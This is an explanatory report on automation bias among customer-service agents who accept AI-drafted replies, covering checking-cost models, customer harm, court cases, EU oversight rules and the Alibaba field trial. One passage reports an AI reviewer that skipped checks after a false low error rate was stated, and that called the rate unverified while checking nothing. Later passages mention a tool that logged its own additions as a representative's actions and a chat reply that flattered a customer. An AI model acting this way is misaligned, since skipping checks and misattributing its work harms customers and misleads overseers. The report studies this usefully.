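Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Psychologists often measure it by how far a person moves toward a piece of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A pathologist who first estimates 20% tumor cells, sees an AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has moved halfway toward the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. People typically move about 30% of the way toward advice, though general practitioners in one study of cancer risk moved 54% of the way toward an AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced their experts' final answers nearly as much as the experts' own first estimates. Moving halfway toward good independent advice is sensible, so a high weight does harm mainly when the advice is bad.

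This measure does not apply well to text, because nobody can go halfway between "your order has shipped" and "your order is still in the warehouse". An agent anchored on a draft would more likely soften the tone and leave the false statement in. Some physicians in the primary care simulation made edits like this, although the simulation can't show that anchoring was the reason. Xu and colleagues saw a related pattern in their quiz questions. When people failed to benefit from the AI's two suggestions, the right answer was often the second one, which suggests they had settled on the first.

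One real-world trial suggests the opposite. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely distinguish them. The physicians apparently did not copy the chatbot's text. But they were using it to inform a consultation, whereas a suggested reply is already written and the agent can send it with one click.

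### Long shifts and rare errors

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention during a long, repetitive task, such as an agent's shift. Two experiments with AI advice found that people sped up over time, but did not find that they became less vigilant.

In one of them, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check ten greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand but said they came from an AI. The workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three figures and 48 seconds on each of the rest. The time they spent was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy, so they may have sped up just because they were learning the task. In the other, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They also spent less time on later applications,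 but they didn't become less accurate.

Both tasks took about an hour or less, while an agent may read suggestions all day. The experiments therefore don't show how people perform after several hours.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether a run of good suggestions makes people careless. Half of the workers saw three correct figures first, and the other half saw three wrong ones. This made no measurable difference to how many errors they caught afterwards, though ten items may be too few for a habit to form.

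Errors could also be harder to catch when they are rare. In visual search, people are more likely to miss a target that seldom appears. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this the low-prevalence effect and cites a 2005 paper by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. If the effect applies to reading, an agent would catch a smaller share of errors from a model that is wrong once in 100 suggestions than from one that is wrong once in ten. None of the experiments with AI-written text described here varied the error rate in a way that would show this. The idea comes from searches through images, where the target is visible, whereas a false delivery date can look just like a correct one.

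### Working against the clock

Agents may check less when they have several chats open or have targets for handle time, the length of a conversation. The evidence comes mostly from other jobs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military. The review found that people skipped independent checks of automated advice especially when they had a lot to attend to.

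The tumor-cell experiment tested time pressure directly by having the experts judge half of the images under a time limit. The limit did not make reversals more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and their wrong answers were further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues add that earlier research is mixed, with some studies finding that people rely on automation less when time is short.

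An agent handling three chats at once has to remember which customer bought the coat in the final sale, and a rule that applies to that customer may not apply to the others. This seems likely to make errors harder to notice, but none of these studies observed agents handling several chats.

### When checking isn't worth it

Verification cost is the time and effort needed to find out whether a suggestion is right. If it is high and the likely benefit of checking is low, a sensible person will often skip the check. Apparent automation bias may then be a reasonable decision not to check.

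Several findings fit this account. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. In *OmniScribble* (2026), a small study of software for animated sketches, users often accepted imperfect proposals because improving them wasn't worth the wait, though five of the eight stepped in at least once. Beck and colleagues varied the effort directly by asking some workers only to mark wrong figures and others to type in the right ones too. Workers who had to supply corrections let more errors through, but their overall accuracy did not fall because they also rejected fewer correct figures.

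Other results from the same experiment are harder to explain by effort alone. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of the workers did not improve anyone's performance, although it was only £0.75. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. And the catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelled or invented number | 82% |
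| Right number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but workers who misunderstood them would not have caught the third kind of error by trying harder. Trying harder would not help an agent who doesn't know that final sales have their own return rule, either.

### How long should an agent check?

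Lijo, an independent researcher, turns the cost of checking into a formula. He assumes that finding an error is like searching for an object with no idea where it is, a problem that the mathematician Bernard Koopman had analyzed for the US Navy by 1946. If a suggestion contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/k)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. An agent who checks for exactly k minutes finds 63% of errors, and one who checks for twice as long finds 86%. Each extra minute therefore finds fewer errors than the one before.

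Let q be the wrong-suggestion rate. A missed error costs c minutes of somebody's time later on, and a caught one costs R minutes to fix, so catching an error saves c − R. After V minutes of checking, the share of suggestions that are wrong and still uncaught is q × e^(−V/k). A little more checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more time than it takes:

q × e^(−V/k) × (c − R) / k > 1

Before the agent has checked anything, V is zero and the exponential equals 1, so checking is worthwhile only if q is greater than k/(c − R). Below this threshold, even the first second of checking costs more than it saves, and the agent should send the suggestion without checking it.

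Above the threshold, she should keep going until the two sides are equal, which happens at

V = k × ln(q ÷ threshold)

When the agent stops checking, the share of suggestions that are wrong and uncaught has fallen to the threshold, k/(c − R), which does not depend on how often the model is wrong. A better model gives her fewer errors to start with, so she reaches the threshold sooner, but the number of errors she accepts stays the same.

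Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent needs 20 seconds on average to find an error, and that a missed error takes up 30 minutes more than a caught one. The threshold is then 20 seconds divided by 1,800 seconds, or 1.1%.

| Wrong-suggestion rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58 seconds | 94% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 44 seconds | 89% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 30 seconds | 78% | 1.1% |
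| 2.5% | 16 seconds | 56% | 1.1% |
| 1% | None | 0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

A company that cut its wrong-suggestion rate from 20% to 2.5% would save 42 seconds of checking per message, but its customers would receive as many errors as before. Customers would receive fewer errors only if the rate fell below 1.1%.

If 5% of suggestions contain errors, the best checking time is about 30 seconds. Howell and colleagues allow the same time for writing a reply unaided, so the suggestion would save no time. The ENCS calculation uses five seconds for an accepted suggestion. Even if the agent spent all five looking for errors, she would catch only about 22% of them, and 3.9% of all suggestions would become accepted errors.

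Checking for five seconds could still be right if errors did little harm. With the same 20-second search and 5% of suggestions wrong, it is the best choice when a missed error wastes about eight and a half minutes more than a caught one, or roughly $1.43 at the $10 an hour in the original case study.

### Where the result fails

The result depends on several assumptions. Each suggestion has at most one error that matters, and a corrected suggestion is right. The agent knows how often suggestions are actually wrong and counts the full cost of a missed error, even if someone else bears it. She also decides in advance how long to check, and reads to the end even after finding an error.

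Lijo tried relaxing some of these assumptions. If the agent stops at the first error she finds, accepted errors are no longer constant but rise slightly as the model improves. With a threshold of 0.85%, for instance, they rise from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong to 0.84% when 2% are. If the chance of finding an error changes during the search, the formula for the best checking time also fails.

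The formula also implies that a longer look would eventually reveal every error. This can be wrong, because people may misunderstand the rules, as the workers with the greenhouse-gas figures did. Rereading a false refund date won't reveal the error either, because the evidence is in the customer's account.

A better model may also leave errors that are harder to find. Suppose an upgrade halves the wrong-suggestion rate from 10% to 5%, but the remaining errors take 40 seconds to find instead of 20. In the example above, the threshold doubles to 2.2%, the agent's best checking time falls from 44 seconds to 32, and accepted errors double. By the same reasoning, making errors easier to find reduces accepted errors even if the model stays the same.

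### Trusting the model too much

An agent can't look up the true wrong-suggestion rate, so she has to act on her estimate. Suppose 5% of suggestions are wrong, as in the example, but she believes only 2.5% are. She checks for 16 seconds instead of 30, and accepted errors double to 2.2%. Saving those 14 seconds adds an average of 20 seconds later.

If an agent believes errors are ten times rarer than they are, she doesn't check at all and sends every wrong suggestion. This saves 30 seconds of checking per message but adds 70 seconds later, for a net loss of 40. If she believes errors are ten times more common than they are, she checks for 76 seconds and loses less overall, 28 seconds per message. The trusting agent still looks better than the well-informed one by ENCS, because ENCS leaves out the errors.

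Lijo tested this prediction on a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people. The model reviewed 40 drafts of a short brief with nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. It could look up the true figures in company filings, one line at a time. Its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. A wrong figure appeared in 30% of the drafts.

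When the instructions gave the true rate, the AI reviewer checked every draft and no errors got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, it looked nothing up for 29 of the 40 drafts, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of all briefs. Adding a warning to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

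The AI reviewer did the arithmetic it was given. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of losing 600 minutes is an expected loss of only 18, so skipping the check would have been reasonable if the true rate had been 3%. The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked at a line that exposed the error, so all the harm came from checking less. The experiment shows how false information about a model's accuracy can undermine an automatic reviewer whose instructions state how much time checks and errors take. Human agents receive no such instructions, and the result is not direct evidence about them.

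People's beliefs about an AI tool's accuracy seem to follow its error rate only loosely. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and got one, three or five out of ten wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use it on new tasks, where each success earned 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five. If people had expected the success rate they had just seen and bid the average payoff, the bids would have fallen from 45 cents to 25. They had reasons to expect a different rate, since they would be writing the tool's instructions themselves. But if agents respond this weakly, their checking will change little when a model gets better or worse.

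### Can a better model make things worse?

In the formula, checking decreases gradually as the model improves. The AI reviewer instead checked either fully or not at all in 96% of the reviews in which it knew the true error rate. Human agents may face a similar choice when the only useful check is to open the customer's account.

Suppose that opening the account takes 60 seconds and always reveals any error, and that a missed error again takes up 30 minutes more than a caught one. Checking then saves time on average if more than 3.3% of suggestions are wrong. At an error rate of 4%, the agent checks every suggestion and no errors reach customers. If a new model lowers the rate to 3%, she stops checking, and accepted errors rise from zero to 3% of suggestions. The expected time spent on checks and missed errors falls from 60 seconds per message to 54, but customers are worse off.

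*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops a mathematical model with the same kind of sudden switch. A worker can do the task herself, hand it to the AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. She chooses what is best for her, but her employer loses more from a failure than she does. She weighs only her own share of the loss from an error, whereas the worker in Lijo's version weighs all of it, including the part that falls on others.

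That difference matters in customer service, where the customer with the wrong refund date may reach a different agent next time. If a missed error takes the first agent only two minutes more than a caught one, the threshold in the chat example rises from 1.1% to 17%. With 5% of suggestions wrong, it then makes sense for her not to check, even if she has no bias or false belief, although the company would want her to spend 30 seconds checking.

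Huang and colleagues show that a more capable AI can lower the quality of some people's work. People who are poor at finding errors become more likely to hand over tasks that they would have done better themselves, especially if they overrate the AI. Tight time limits can also lead people to hand over work or check less. Those who are good at finding errors tend to benefit from a more capable AI.

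The researchers illustrate the model with data from one clinician. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts' findings in 17 of 38 chest X-ray cases. With AI help, the clinician matched them in 15 and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them in 14. The two-case difference between working alone and with AI could be chance, and the researchers present the exercise as a way to fit the model to data rather than as a test of it.

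Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters is closer to a test with people. The recruiters had to judge each applicant's mathematical ability, which the researcher knew from an international survey. Some had no AI, and others saw recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. Those with AI knew how accurate it was and practiced with it first, so ignorance of the error rate can't explain the results.

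Recruiters with the AI that was 85% accurate spent less time on each application than those with the 75% accurate AI, and followed its recommendations more often. They were also less accurate themselves. This difference in accuracy was clear on a ten-point scale that accounted for their confidence, but on a simple count of right and wrong decisions it was small enough to be due to chance. The difference came mostly from experienced recruiters, who used their own judgment more when the AI was weaker.

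The recommendations were predictions about people, not drafted text, and checking a statement about an order may be easier than judging a stranger's ability at mathematics. Dell'Acqua also found that the relationship reversed when the AI was always correct, and recruiters using that AI got the best results. Recruiters with either of the imperfect AIs still did better, on average, than those who worked alone.

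## What harm reaches the customer, and who pays for it?

An agent may consider only her own share of the loss from an error, and her employer may likewise overlook the customer's share because it never appears in the company's accounts.

### One wrong refund deadline

Suppose the customer in the earlier refund example paid $120 for her coat, believed the agent who said she had 60 days to return it, and posted it back on day 45, two weeks after the real deadline. What happens next depends on her and on the company. The amounts below are invented, except for $7.80, the average cost of a human-assisted contact according to Deloitte Digital's survey.

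| What happens | Customer's loss | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse refuses the coat and sends it back | $9 in postage | Handling and return postage |
| She contacts the company again | Half an hour | $7.80 |
| The company honors the 60 days | Nothing more | $120, less the resale value of the coat |
| The company refuses to pay | $120, less whatever the coat is worth to her | Perhaps her future purchases |
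| She disputes the card payment | Several more hours | Staff time and perhaps a fee |
| She gives up | $120, less whatever the coat is worth to her | Nothing it can see |

Other people lose a little too. A second agent takes the angry call, which may lengthen his average handle time, and the bank's staff have to investigate the disputed payment.

A refund moves most of the loss from the customer to the company. It does not add $120 to the total harm, so adding the customer and company columns together could count the same money twice.

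If the agent had given the right deadline, the customer would have returned the coat in time and got a refund. If she now gives up on the refund, the company keeps a sale it would have lost without the wrong answer. ENCS also counts the agent as having saved 6.94 cents. A cost model built from refunds, repeat contacts and complaints would count this outcome as a success.

Errors that deny customers something are even less visible. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that she can't return a faulty coat, she may never learn that she had a right to a refund, and so never complain. If the agent instead wrongly tells her that she has 60 days to return it, she will discover the mistake when the company turns her away on day 45.

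The company may still lose money later if the customer stops trusting it. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a European study of AI shopping assistants, which found that people who saw incorrect advice felt much more strongly that the service had failed them. Their trust in the assistant may then have influenced whether they would keep using it or buy the product. The study was about AI assistants rather than human agents, and a customer who never discovers an error has no reason to trust the company less.

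### Where money can't repair the mistake

A shop can fix most of its mistakes by paying for them. The harm is worse when the customer can't get back what she lost, or finds out too late to do anything.

Suppose a benefits office tells a claimant he has 60 days to appeal a decision, when the law allows 30. The employee who sent the message may have no power to reopen the case, and the claimant could lose months of income. The office, meanwhile, spends less on benefits. The claimant's landlord or relatives may bear some of the cost if he can't pay his rent.

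Customers can take longer to discover that financial advice was wrong. If an agent wrongly tells a saver that she can withdraw money from her pension tax-free, she may not find out until the tax bill arrives, after she has spent the money.

In medicine, the loss may be permanent. In the primary care simulation, the draft attributed a fictional child's ketoacidosis to a stomach bug. A real parent who believed that explanation might have waited at home while the child became critically ill. The family would bear the harm first, and a hospital or insurer, rather than the clinic that sent the message, might pay for the emergency treatment.

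Severity also varies within a single company. A retailer that sells coats may also sell child car seats. An agent who gives the wrong delivery date for a seat causes some annoyance, but one who wrongly says the seat is not under a safety recall could contribute to a child's death. None of the studies discussed here measured the average loss from wrong replies in these sectors, so these comparisons rest on reasoning about what customers do with the information.

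### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a wrong automated reply to a customer shows how a tribunal assigns the loss. The case involved a chatbot rather than a tool that assists human agents, so no human reviewed the reply before the customer saw it.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied for the discount within a week and spent months emailing the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline says it provided a $200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept.

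In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. The claim has five parts. The last column below shows how each part would probably apply if a human agent had sent the same words, which Rivers did not have to decide.

| What the customer must prove | The chatbot's reply | The same reply from an agent |
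|---|---|---|
| The company owed the customer a duty of care | It did, as a business serving a consumer | No change |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The airline had admitted this | No change |
| The company was careless | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | The company can point to the agent's review, and the customer to how little time the agent had |
| The customer reasonably relied on the statement | A customer need not check one part of a website against another | Probably easier to prove, because a person answered |
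| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the full fare | No change |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Human reviewers can also add errors, and Rivers appears to have set the damages C$10 too low. The two fares listed in the ruling add up to C$1,640.36, as Moffatt had calculated, but Rivers changed the total to C$1,630.36.

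The award was worth about US$600, roughly what the GPT-3 suggestions in the 2023 case study would have saved over 14,000 messages. The US$600 excludes the time of the airline's staff, one of whom represented it before the tribunal. But few customers would go as far as Moffatt, and someone with a $120 coat would probably give up much sooner. Moffatt had saved a screenshot, argued the case without a lawyer and waited almost 15 months from the first application to the ruling.

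Lawyers disagree somewhat about the ruling's importance. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) calls it a milestone, but also an incremental development of existing law on automated tools. The law professor Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautions that it is a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but did not supply them, and a company that supplied its terms might have a better defense.

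### When an employee sends the message

In common-law countries such as Canada, Britain and the United States, an employer is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, a rule called vicarious liability. If an agent sends a customer a false refund deadline, the company therefore can't normally escape a claim by blaming the agent, and it is unlikely to escape one by blaming the software.

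Human review could help the company argue that it took reasonable care, especially if agents had the customer's records and enough time to read them. The argument would be weaker if the company's targets left agents five seconds per suggestion, because the review would then look like a formality. This is an inference from the general rules, and none of the rulings described here settles it.

An agent may also be personally liable, but a customer has little reason to sue someone on a low hourly wage when the employer can pay. The agent is more likely to face a warning or a lower performance score.

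Some professionals have further duties to the people they serve. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* explains that a lawyer who signs a court filing in New York certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry and that the arguments aren't frivolous. A lawyer who signs AI text without checking it has broken that duty, even if a program invented the cases. Retail agents make no comparable certification when they send a message.

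### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Court filings provide the largest public record of people accepting false AI text. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. It listed about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

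Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. These people harmed their own cases, so they are closer to a customer using a chatbot than to an agent helping a customer. The smaller group of cases with lawyers is more relevant, because the lawyer accepts the AI's text and a client may suffer.

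The worst outcome for a client came in February 2026 in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case in New York. Judge Failla wrote that the lawyer Steven Feldman filed a brief for Affable that cited at least 13 nonexistent cases and attributed quotations to eight real cases that did not contain them. Two days later, a lawyer for another defendant sent him a list of the errors. Feldman replied that he could not verify some citations because he had given up an expensive database subscription. He also admitted accepting suggested citation formats without realizing they were wrong.

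Feldman's explanation fits the earlier account of how much effort verification takes, but it did not persuade Judge Failla. One of his later citations was wrong even though he and others had cited the same case correctly in earlier filings. After he filed more false citations and could not answer her questions in court, she struck Affable's filings and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its arguments.

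The penalty was for repeated misconduct, so a client would be unlikely to lose a case over one false citation that its lawyer overlooked and promptly corrected. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy would be to sue the lawyer for malpractice, which means paying for a second case to recover its loss from the first.

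UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a similar result in a case with repeated violations of court rules. The court permanently dismissed the clients' claims (a dismissal "with prejudice") and imposed a $15,500 penalty on the clients and their out-of-state lawyers. It also ordered the lawyers to pay more than $94,000 toward the other side's legal costs.

Most penalties are milder. In the decisions Charlotin lists from late April and early May 2026, courts often only warned people who had represented themselves. Lawyers who had to pay owed between $1,000 and $17,200. Some of the listed errors also got past the people deciding the cases. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent legal authorities, so two parties who had apparently done nothing wrong lost a finished decision.

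The database doesn't measure how often lawyers accept false text, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed and a court discussed. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for errors, and they can search for every cited case. Customers rarely have that incentive or a comparable way to check what agents tell them, so a much larger share of agents' errors probably goes unnoticed.

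### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a review of the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025). Academics raised concerns, and in August a newspaper asked the firm about four suspicious sources.

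That September, Deloitte (2025) told the finance department in a letter that its staff had used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. The team had received training on the importance of checking AI output against its sources. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others, and a second review found more. This is the clearest public example in this report of what the cost model for agent assistance leaves out, because people read the AI's text, fixed part of it and passed the rest to a client.

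Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the employment department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letters suggest different causes. If the staff followed the process, a trained team's review was not good enough, but if they skipped part of it, a full review might have worked. An outsider can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

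Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, or 22%, of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department said the corrected version kept the substance of the review. The refund does not necessarily match the harm, since it doesn't show how much time civil servants spent on the matter or how much the publicity harmed Deloitte. It also didn't go to the academics whose names appeared on the false references.

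### The missing customer-service case

None of the public cases described here involves an agent who sent a customer a wrong AI suggestion. Such errors could be common without becoming public, because the sums are usually small, the conversations are private, and the customer sees only the finished message.

*Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI* (Sohail, 2026) describes a complaint that illustrates the last difficulty. A customer of Verizon, the American phone company, posted on Reddit about a live chat in which she had asked about poor service at her home. The reply attributed the problem to an outdated address. When she objected, the next message praised her "excellent catch" and withdrew the explanation. The article refers to the sender as both a representative and a chatbot. A person may have typed the messages or sent suggestions, or software may have answered alone,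 and the customer had no way to find out.

The closest example involves orders rather than replies. PhoneArena's *Verizon reps are fighting their own AI* quotes 2025 Reddit posts by people who appear to be Verizon sales staff. One wrote that an AI tool had added Disney, Netflix and Apple One to a customer's quote during a simple trade-in, and that a representative working quickly could miss them. The representative could not remove the additions until the billing cycle ended and had to call customer service to fight for a credit. The tool also attributed the additions to the representative in its notes.

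Nobody has confirmed the posts. If they are accurate, the customer faced unwanted charges, the representative spent time undoing them and was recorded as being at fault, and Verizon may have kept the revenue from customers who didn't notice.

### What oversight rules require

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the relevant text, says providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed. It must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions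 for areas such as law enforcement.

These duties apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, which are either AI in regulated products or AI put to particular uses. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* includes access to essential services among those uses, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment. Software that drafts replies about coat refunds almost certainly falls outside both groups. Software that decides who qualifies for public benefits is much more likely to be high-risk, but a tool that only drafts answers to claimants' questions is harder to classify.

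The oversight duties don't apply yet, either. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market before those dates generally don't have to meet the duties unless their design later changes significantly.

In ordinary customer service, companies that provide or use AI have a weaker duty. They must take measures to help their staff understand it, but under the amended law they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm COBALT, but telling people that AI was involved doesn't make anyone check what it wrote.

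Awareness of automation bias is also a limited remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias, and that a duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. The trial of physicians with AI training gives some support to the argument about causes. An agent who knows about automation bias may still have no time to open the customer's account.

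American courts have made a more specific demand of people who file documents. In 2026, one state began requiring them to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A lawyer can comply by looking up each case, and a court can easily check whether the lawyer did. A comparable rule for agents might require them to open the order before confirming a delivery date.

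New consumer rules instead focus on access to a person. From January 1, 2027, Californians can demand a human agent, and the company must provide one within 15 minutes or schedule a conversation within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). New York City has proposed requiring businesses to record whether customers reach a person, but Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* points out that these records would not show whether the person fixed the problem. A company could meet that requirement even if its human agent sent the customer a wrong AI suggestion.

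## Do field trials of AI-assisted customer service detect the harm?

A field trial might show how often agents send customers wrong suggestions, which court rulings and forum posts can't, because it compares agents who have the software with agents who don't during ordinary work with real customers. Researchers have made this comparison at three companies, with almost six million chats in total. Service got faster, and customers were on average about as satisfied as before or more so. But none of the researchers checked whether the agents' replies were true, so any harm from accepted errors would appear only indirectly, such as in lower ratings or in customers coming back with the same problem.

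### The Alibaba experiment

The most detailed evidence comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace in China. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, describe an experiment with 5,940 agents who handled refunds, exchanges, repairs and similar problems. All had been in the job for less than a year. From January 23 to February 19, 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen agents access to agent assistance, and the other 3,045 worked without it. The data cover 2.56 million chats, including those from a four-week baseline period before the experiment.

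The assistant showed agents a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed next step, such as speeding up an exchange, as text they could send with one click.

Agents with access used a suggestion in only 21.5% of their chats, so Ni and colleagues report two effects. The effect of access is the difference between agents who had the assistant and agents who didn't, whether or not they used it. The effect of use is an estimate of how results would change if an agent went from never using suggestions to using one in every chat. The researchers couldn't simply compare chats with and without a used suggestion, because agents might use suggestions mostly in easy chats. Instead, they divided the effect of access by the increase in use that access caused. In the data on ratings, access raised use by 22.8 percentage points and the average rating by 0.042 points out of five, so the effect of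 use is

0.042 ÷ 0.228 = 0.184 points

This calculation assumes that access has no effect unless the agent uses a suggestion. A suggestion could still influence an agent who reads it and types something else, but the researchers found no clear effect among agents who had access and never used it.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the customer's issue | −7.9% | −27.6% |
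| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers returning within three days about the same issue | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Customers liked the service better but were just as likely to come back. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant helped agents diagnose problems and communicate, while Alibaba's rules about what agents could offer stayed the same.

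When agents used a suggestion, they usually sent it unedited. On an average day, agents with access sent an unedited suggestion in 21.9% of their chats and an edited one in 7.0%. The unedited share rose steadily over the four weeks while the edited share hardly changed, so the experiment may have ended before agents' habits settled. Recorded decision times averaged 6 to 8 seconds, little more than the 5 seconds allowed in the ENCS calculation. These figures do not show that agents accepted errors, because a correct suggestion needs no editing.

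The researchers came closest to testing whether suggestions were correct when they compared each suggestion's category, inferred from keywords, with the one the agent had to record at the end of the chat, such as refund or exchange. Agents used suggestions in 22.8% of chats where the two categories matched and 19.1% where they didn't, so a mismatch reduced the chance of use by only about a sixth. The overall rate of use implies that roughly a third of the chats had a mismatch.

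A mismatch can be harmless. For example, the researchers counted generic phrases such as "How may I help you?" as mismatches unless the customer was making a first contact. A suggestion can also name the right category but give a false refund date. The comparison therefore can't provide a catch rate.

Alibaba surveyed agents five months later and received 834 responses. About two thirds said they tended to follow suggestions in busy periods, when they would presumably have the least time to check them. But in the experiment, agents used suggestions slightly less when they had more chats open. About half of the 35 top-ranked agents who wrote a comment in the survey raised concerns about accuracy.

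### Worse results for the best agents

The averages conceal large differences between agents. Ni and colleagues divided them into fifths by their customer ratings before the experiment.

| Agents by earlier rating | Chats with a used suggestion | Effect of access on rating | Simple before-and-after change in rating | Effect of access on repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | +0.81 | +0.80 | 0.0 points |
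| Second fifth | 25.3% | +0.19 | +0.26 | −0.1 points |
| Middle fifth | 21.9% | +0.08 | +0.14 | −0.2 points |
| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.3 points |
| Top fifth | 18.3% | −0.28 | −0.16 | +0.9 points |

The before-and-after column covers only agents with access. The only statistically significant change in repeat contacts among the five groups is the increase for the top fifth.

Accepted errors could produce this pattern, but Ni and colleagues favor another explanation. When top agents used suggestions, they spent about 27% more time away in other chats and took 9% longer to reply. Most of the additional repeat contacts from their customers came within ten minutes of the end of the chat. That timing fits a slow or incomplete answer better than a false refund date, which a customer would usually discover later. But customers can notice some errors immediately, such as when an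 agent says a parcel has shipped and the customer's app shows that it hasn't.

The researchers also found little support for the idea that top agents relied too much on poor suggestions. Top agents used fewer suggestions than the lowest fifth and favored suggestions from matching categories to a similar degree. However, this test also looked only at the category of a suggestion and did not check whether its facts were correct.

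The fall in top agents' ratings may also be partly regression to the mean. Some agents reach the top fifth through a lucky month, and their ratings will tend to drop afterwards with or without AI, just as those of unlucky agents at the bottom will tend to rise. Comparing top agents who had access with top agents who didn't would remove the problem, and Ni and colleagues say that random assignment achieves this. But the regression model they report makes one adjustment per day for all agents, with no separate adjustment listed for each fifth, and its estimates are close to the simple before-and-after changes. Both the gain at the bottom and the loss at the top may therefore be smaller than they look.

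### Two earlier studies

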